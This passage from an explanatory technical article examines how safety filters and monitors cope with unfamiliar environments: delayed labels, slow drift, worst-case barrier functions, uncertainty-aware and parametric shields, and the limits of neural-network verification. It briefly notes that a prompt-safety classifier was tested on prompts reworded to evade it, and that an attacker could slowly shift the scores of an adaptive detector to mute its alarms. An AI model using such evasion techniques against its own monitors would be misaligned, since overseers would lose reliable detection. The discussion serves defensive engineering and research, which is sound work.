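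A filter that uses a single working rate can overreact to late feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that such a filter may issue several predictions before it observes the effect of an update. On the slower server with a ten-step delay, the autoscaler would miss ten times before the first report arrived. The ten reports would lower the filter's working rate from 0.05 to −0.425, and it would block every cut for 183 steps. With ten separate sequences, it would block every cut for 30 steps.

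El Halabi and Brandt simulated sudden shifts with delays of up to 40 steps. Coverage over the latest 100 steps usually took between 100 and 240 steps to recover. The averaging explains part of this, since each miss stays in the average for 100 steps. Longer delays made the drop in coverage deeper but did not consistently prolong it. The researchers chose the learning rate for each setting by comparing results on the simulated data, which operators could not do during a real move.

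The reason labels arrive late also matters. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that its monitoring guarantee still holds with late labels if the lateness is unrelated to the outcomes. Latency data can violate this condition because the slowest requests are measured last, and a request that times out may never be measured. Malware labels can violate it too if analysts take longest to label the hardest programs.

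A filter does not get feedback on every decision. For example, people may never check a harmful prompt that it passes. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study filters that must choose between deciding a case and requesting its true label. Their method requests labels at random and uses them to estimate how each of several thresholds would have performed. The requests must be random because labels for only the suspicious cases would give a biased estimate of the errors on the rest.

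The method was tested on a classifier that labels prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on prompts reworded to evade it. The method requested labels for about 5% of the 6,404 reworded prompts and answered the others with a set of possible categories. At one setting, the sets were meant to contain the true category for 75% of prompts, and they did for 72% to 78%, depending on the number of thresholds. Adaptive conformal inference produced somewhat smaller sets that contained the true category about as often, but it received the correct label for every prompt.

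The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. For *m* possible thresholds and *T* prompts, expected coverage is at least

nominal coverage − (2√(ln *m*) + 1) / *T*^(1/3).

With 32 thresholds and 6,404 prompts, a nominal 75% level guarantees only about 50%. The sets contained three to six categories on average. If a set includes both "safe" and a risk category, the operator still needs a rule for whether to block the prompt.

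The autoscaler's operators could use the same idea by letting through a small random share of the cuts the filter would block, to collect outcomes they would otherwise not see.

### Adapting to a slow decline

A filter that discards old data can adapt to a system that is slowly getting worse. El Halabi and Brandt's version keeps only the latest few hundred errors, which speeds up its response to a sudden shift but leaves no record of how the system used to behave.

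The danger is greatest for filters that set their threshold from their own recent scores. In the earlier example, the detector's safe inputs score 0 on average and unsafe ones score 3. Such a detector could reset its threshold each day to flag the top 5% of scores from the last 30 days. If the system deteriorates so slowly that all scores rise by 0.01 a day, ordinary inputs score 3 on average after 300 days, as high as typical unsafe inputs did at the start. The original threshold of 1.645 would then flag 91% of inputs, but the adaptive one flags only about 7%, so the alarm rate looks almost normal. An attacker who can influence the scores could cause the same drift deliberately.

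A filter that adjusts to real outcomes is less exposed, but it counts misses without measuring their size. Answers 1 ms and 400 ms outside the margin each count as one error. The autoscaler could therefore keep its miss rate at 5% while the misses became more damaging.

Operators can limit this risk by deciding in advance what the filter may not adjust. The autoscaler's 100 ms limit should stay fixed while the margin changes, so that growing errors lead to fewer cuts rather than slower service. Operators can also keep the original calibration errors and investigate if the margin reaches 30 ms, twice its initial value. If the errors grew by 0.5 ms a day, the margin would reach 30 ms in about a month, and the operators could then retrain the model or repair the server.

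## Can a filter be designed to hold in environments it has not seen?

An adaptive threshold cannot change until errors or unusual inputs arrive from the new environment. Designers can also try to prepare a filter for environments nobody has observed. They still have to assume something about those environments, but not necessarily that they will resemble past ones.

### Planning for the worst case

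A designer can choose a range of conditions and make the filter safe for the worst of them. One way to do this uses a control barrier function, *h*, the quantity that ATOM-CBF keeps positive. An ordinary filter of this kind permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate of change that the model predicts and α is a positive constant. While this condition holds, *h* can shrink by no more than a fixed proportion each second, so it never drops below zero. Now suppose the real rate can be lower than the predicted one by as much as δ. The designer replaces the zero with δ:

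d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ δ

The real rate is then still at least −α*h*, so *h* stays positive in every environment where the model's error is δ or less.

A wider range leaves the controller less freedom. Suppose each cut by the autoscaler may use up at most half of the remaining margin. At a latency of 60 ms the margin is 40 ms, so the largest rise in latency that the model may predict for a cut is

40 / 2 − δ = 20 − δ.

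If δ is 5 ms, the filter permits cuts with a predicted rise of up to 15 ms. If δ is 15 ms, the limit is 5 ms, and if δ is 20 ms, the filter permits no cuts. To allow for the 40 ms error on the slower server, the filter would have to refuse every cut unless latency was already below 20 ms. Most of those refusals would be unnecessary on the original server.

The region that engineers can prove safe may be small even when the model is exact. Wabersich and colleagues give the equations for a simple switching filter on a balancing pendulum, and the safe region calculated from them covers only about 17% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. Some of the excluded states would lead to failure anyway, but computing the safety value function exactly recovers the others. Allowing for disturbances would shrink the safe region further.

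Worst-case planning relies on the model's error staying within δ. Past data alone cannot justify that limit, because the error on a fifth type of server could be larger than any measured on the first four. Physical knowledge can sometimes justify it. For example, an engineer can look up how slippery an icy road gets and set a car's filter to allow for it, but it is harder to identify the slowest server that a service might run on.

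### Treating unfamiliarity as a failure

Designers who cannot state a range can have the filter keep the system where its model seems reliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this approach to robots that use cameras. Its filter, UNISafe, depends on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. The filter learns its safety values from futures that the world model generates, and some of these futures are badly wrong. In one example, the training data contained no cars entering a certain obstacle. When the world model simulated a car entering it, the car jumped out to a safe position. A filter trained on that simulation would learn that driving into the obstacle is harmless.

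UNISafe adds an ensemble of networks that each predict the next list of numbers. Its uncertainty score, *u*, measures the disagreement between them and leaves out noise. Conformal prediction then sets a threshold, ε. Steps within a run depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. They take a high quantile of *u* from each run and then a high quantile of those values. The filter's safety margin becomes

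min { ordinary safety margin, κ(ε − *u*) }

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the ensemble disagrees too much. The safety value function treats both as failures, so the fallback takes over while the robot can still avoid the unfamiliar region. An ordinary OOD detector would raise its alarm only once the robot was there.

The researchers first tested UNISafe on a simulated car, using 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden zone. The filter accepted 93% of the safe states and rejected 95% of the unsafe ones, although it had no examples of failure. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter rejected only 43% of the unsafe states.

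In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is a similar filter without the uncertainty check.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
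| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with noise left in the score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate compared with using no filter, but one attempt in five still failed. The version that did not separate noise from disagreement failed slightly less often, mainly because it left far more attempts unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of which failed. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. The test included no safe sequences, so it could not measure how often the filter would interrupt safe play.

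Many unfamiliar states are safe, so a filter that intervenes whenever a state is unfamiliar can interrupt a task unnecessarily. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. To create a shift, they delayed the camera images or changed the time step of the world model. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they compared, but the arm often stalled. The filter repeatedly classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback, which could not bring the arm back to familiar states.

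Compression can make a filter too cautious as well. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation may produce the same compressed list of numbers. The filter then treats them alike, and it refuses both if its designers calibrated it to accept few failures. The autoscaler would have this problem in a mixed fleet, because its latency model has no input for the type of server. To protect the slow servers, the filter would have to refuse cuts that are safe on the fast ones. Of the three designs in the paper, the one with a separate encoder for safety information refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

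More data can make a filter less restrictive. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) let a policy explore only where its model's predictions have low uncertainty. They add the new data to the model's training set, which enlarges this region, and then train a less restrictive filter. On simulated balancing and walking tasks, their method had at most about a hundredth as many failures during training as earlier methods. After a move, operators would have to repeat this cycle in the new environment, so the filter would become less restrictive only gradually.

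UNISafe can also fail to detect danger. In another of Cao and Bansal's tests, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the ensemble's members had been trained on the same data and made the same wrong prediction, so the ensemble's score hardly changed and the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter that Huriot and colleagues designed also failed, because it checks its network only against itself and for several steps found no error. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the predicted state with the observed one, so it widened its margin once the predictions went wrong, and the car avoided the obstacle.

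UNISafe therefore assumes that a prediction is correct wherever the ensemble agrees. The slower server violates this assumption too. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar input does not guarantee a correct prediction, and assume no unknown disturbances occur while the robot runs.

### Proving safety for a family of environments

An engineer can sometimes describe how environments differ without knowing which one the system will run in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the engineer prove safety once, with some numbers left unspecified, and fill in limits on those numbers while the system runs.

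Their main example is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. A learned controller chooses an acceleration *u*, but the real acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ depend on the train and are unknown. The shield, which is their name for the filter, keeps a lower limit on θ and an upper limit on φ. If *B* is the strongest braking command, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

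(lower limit on θ) × *B* − (upper limit on φ).

The shield allows an acceleration only if the train could maintain it until the next decision and still stop in time at this guaranteed rate. Otherwise, the shield applies the brakes. The engineer proves that this rule is safe for every θ and φ within the limits, using a program that checks the proof.

Measurements then make the shield less cautious without changing the proof. For example, a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its strongest braking command is 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s², and the train needs 20² / (2 × 0.4) = 500 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.02, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.88 m/s² and the stopping distance drops to 227 metres.

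Because measurements are noisy, each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The operators therefore set a safety budget, the total probability of failure they will tolerate, such as one in a million. Each update uses up part of the budget, and when none is left, the shield stops updating its limits. This keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below the original budget.

Strict budgets are affordable when the noise follows a normal distribution. If the shield averages *n* direct measurements with standard deviation σ, it has to add a margin of

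*z* × σ / √*n*

where *z* depends on the share of the budget spent. Spending one in a million on a single update gives a *z* of about 4.75. Dividing the budget equally among 100 updates raises it only to 5.61, so each margin is 18% wider. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and 25 measurements, the margin is about 0.11 m/s².

The shield must choose and weight its measurements without using their values, and it must not use the same measurement in more than one control cycle. Without these rules, a learning program could keep only the readings that justified faster driving, and the stated probabilities would be false.

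The guarantee covers only what Feng and colleagues call "compatible" environments, where the engineer's equations and noise distribution are correct. If the wheels slip on wet rails and a stronger braking command no longer slows the train more, no values of θ and φ describe this, so the proof doesn't apply. The limits can also become outdated, because updates only tighten them. If θ falls below a lower limit that the shield has already raised, the shield's calculations will overstate the strength of the train's brakes. Feng and colleagues restart the estimates whenever a training episode may take place in a different environment. Operators would need to do the same after a move to a new site, with starting limits loose enough to include the true values there.

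For the autoscaler, the family might be "real latency equals predicted latency plus a fixed delay". If the operators assume that the delay is at most 60 ms, the filter permits cuts with a predicted latency of up to 40 ms. Measurements on the slower server might lower this limit to 42 ms, and the filter would then permit cuts with a predicted latency of up to 58 ms. This works only if the delay is fixed. If it grows with load, the family is wrong. Jamshidi and colleagues found that simple corrections of this sort often failed after severe changes.

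The parametric method assumes that the new environment belongs to a known family, rather than that it resembles past environments. This assumption is reasonable for trains, whose motion follows well-understood equations. For a cloud service, an engineer would first have to find equations that describe all of its queues, caches and other customers' jobs.

### Training with a way to recover

The designs so far mostly do not change the task policy. Training the policy and the filter together may help both work in new environments, particularly if the filter protects the policy's ability to stop. A robot can satisfy an ordinary barrier condition at every moment and still end up moving too fast to brake in time.

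*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses this problem for a four-legged robot with a laser scanner. The robot's fallback is to slow to a halt. Before each action, the filter simulates four seconds of this manoeuvre and checks the robot's distance from 120 scanned points at 20 future moments, giving 2,400 conditions. It combines these and other conditions into one number that is never higher than the smallest margin. A short formula then gives the smallest correction to the policy's command that keeps this number within its limit. The calculation took 2.5 ms, compared with 30.5 ms when a solver handled every condition separately.

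Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five simulated maps with the filter switched on, then tested it on three new maps. The low-shift map has more obstacles in the rows familiar from training, the medium-shift map has narrower passages, and the high-shift map has obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even narrower passages. Each result in the table comes from 500 attempts, and the times are averages over successful attempts only. SEA-Nav is an existing learned navigation method for legged robots.

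| Method | Success, low shift | Success, medium shift | Success, high shift | Time, medium shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 26.3 s |
| Filter that checks only current safety | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 24.8 s |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0% | 14.2 s |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 28.1 s |
| SAFTER's conditions with a numerical solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 29.5 s |

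Checking for recoverability made the largest difference. The two methods that did so beat the rest on every map, and neither was consistently better than the other. SAFTER's successful runs took three to four seconds longer than those of the filter that checked only current safety, and about twice as long as SEA-Nav's where SEA-Nav succeeded. SAFTER took wider detours around obstacles, which left room to stop. In 30 real-robot trials on each of two layouts, SAFTER succeeded 73.3% and 76.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% and 16.7% for the best other method on each layout.

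How the policy learned from the filter mattered as much as the filter itself. SAFTER's training takes into account how each correction depends on the policy's command. When Cinun and Hu replaced this calculation with a crude approximation and left the filter unchanged, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Their training also penalised the policy whenever the filter corrected it. Without that penalty, success rose to 76.2% on the high-shift map and 94.4% on the medium one, but fell to 95.6% on the low one. A policy that learns to avoid corrections may rely on behaviour that works only on the training maps.

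SAFTER has a safety proof, but the simulated robot using it collided, fell or touched the outer wall in 38.6% of its attempts on the high-shift map. The proof applies to a simplified robot whose filter acts continuously and always has a safe command available. The simulated robot received a new command only ten times a second, and a separate program controlled its legs.

SAFTER assumes that the fallback will work in the new environment as it did in the old one. The tests changed the obstacles but not the robot or the ground, so they did little to check this assumption. On a slippery floor the robot would need more room to stop, and the 2,400 conditions could all be wrong at once.

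### Training on varied networks

Designers can also train a controller in many environments, hoping the next one will fall within the range of those environments. But variety alone was not enough for the malware detectors trained in two sandboxes or the video controllers trained on Puffer's recordings.

Congestion control provides another test. A congestion controller sets how much data a computer may send before it receives confirmation that earlier data arrived. Too much causes queues and losses in the network, and too little wastes capacity. Orca, a learned controller, takes the amount set by a standard hand-written method and multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four.

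Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found in *C3* that Orca behaved unpredictably even after training on many network conditions. When they added random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements, its use of the available capacity fell by as much as 18%. Their own system, C3, trains the same kind of controller on 256 emulated connections at once, ranging from 6 to 192 megabits per second, with minimum round-trip delays of 4 to 400 ms. It also rewards the controller for obeying formal rules, such as not sending more when recent delays have been high, or less when they have been low.

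To check a rule, C3 feeds a whole range of delays through the neural network instead of a single value. For example, if one unit computes 3*a* − 2*b*, where *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 6. Repeating this through every layer gives a range that contains all possible outputs. If the whole output range obeys the rule, this proves that the network obeys it for every delay in the input range. If only part of the output range does, the reward is proportional to that part, so the controller can improve before it passes completely.

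The calculated range can be wider than the true one. For *a* − *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the method gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. C3 reduces this overestimate by dividing the delays into narrower slices, five during training and 50 during testing. Using more slices makes the proofs more precise but takes longer.

On 18 artificial and four recorded connections, C3 provably obeyed the high-delay half of the rule on 50% to 66% of steps and the low-delay half on 62% to 71%. These shares were roughly two to six times Orca's. C3's 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 78% lower than Orca's. Yang and colleagues trained a separate controller to follow a second rule, that its decisions should hardly change when delay measurements are slightly wrong. Measurement errors of up to 5% reduced its use of capacity by at most 2%. The checks slowed training to about a fifth of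 Orca's speed.

A proof of this kind holds for every delay in the range, so it stays valid even if some delays become more or less common. But it covers only one decision at a time and takes the other measurements, such as the rate of lost data, as given. It is also useful only if the rule suits the new network. C3 used 7.5% less capacity than Orca on highly variable connections with long queues, because the rule required it to speed up only after most of a queue had drained.

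### Why proofs remain limited

In most tests, at least a third of the steps lacked proof that C3's network obeyed its rules, even though the network is small. Larger networks are harder to check. A typical unit in a neural network follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so an exact proof may have to consider every combination of formulas. C3's network has two layers of 256 units, which allows up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of these in groups, but the worst-case amount of work still grows exponentially with the number of units. Range calculations avoid this growth, but their ranges tend to become looser with each layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) calls scalability essential because networks can have millions of parameters.

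Engineers also have to express what they want in a form that a program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists scalability and finding suitable specifications among the main difficulties for systems that a neural network controls. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that current tools can express only a limited range of properties. It also says that, for controllers that learn by trial and error, a correct and useful simplified model of the environment is difficult to produce.

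The autoscaler's operators want every answer within 100 ms. Proving that this holds would require a model of the servers, queues and traffic as well as the neural network, because response time depends on the whole service. C3 does not support rules about sequences of decisions because, as Yang and colleagues note, such rules require a model of the computer network, which generally involves strong assumptions.

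The operators could instead prove that the controller itself always follows a rule, such as "never remove a processor while more than 50 requests are waiting". The proof would hold on any machine, but a limit of 50 might not suit every machine. A server that handles 1,000 requests per second clears 50 in 50 ms. One that handles 400 per second takes 125 ms, so customers could wait too long even though the controller never broke the rule.
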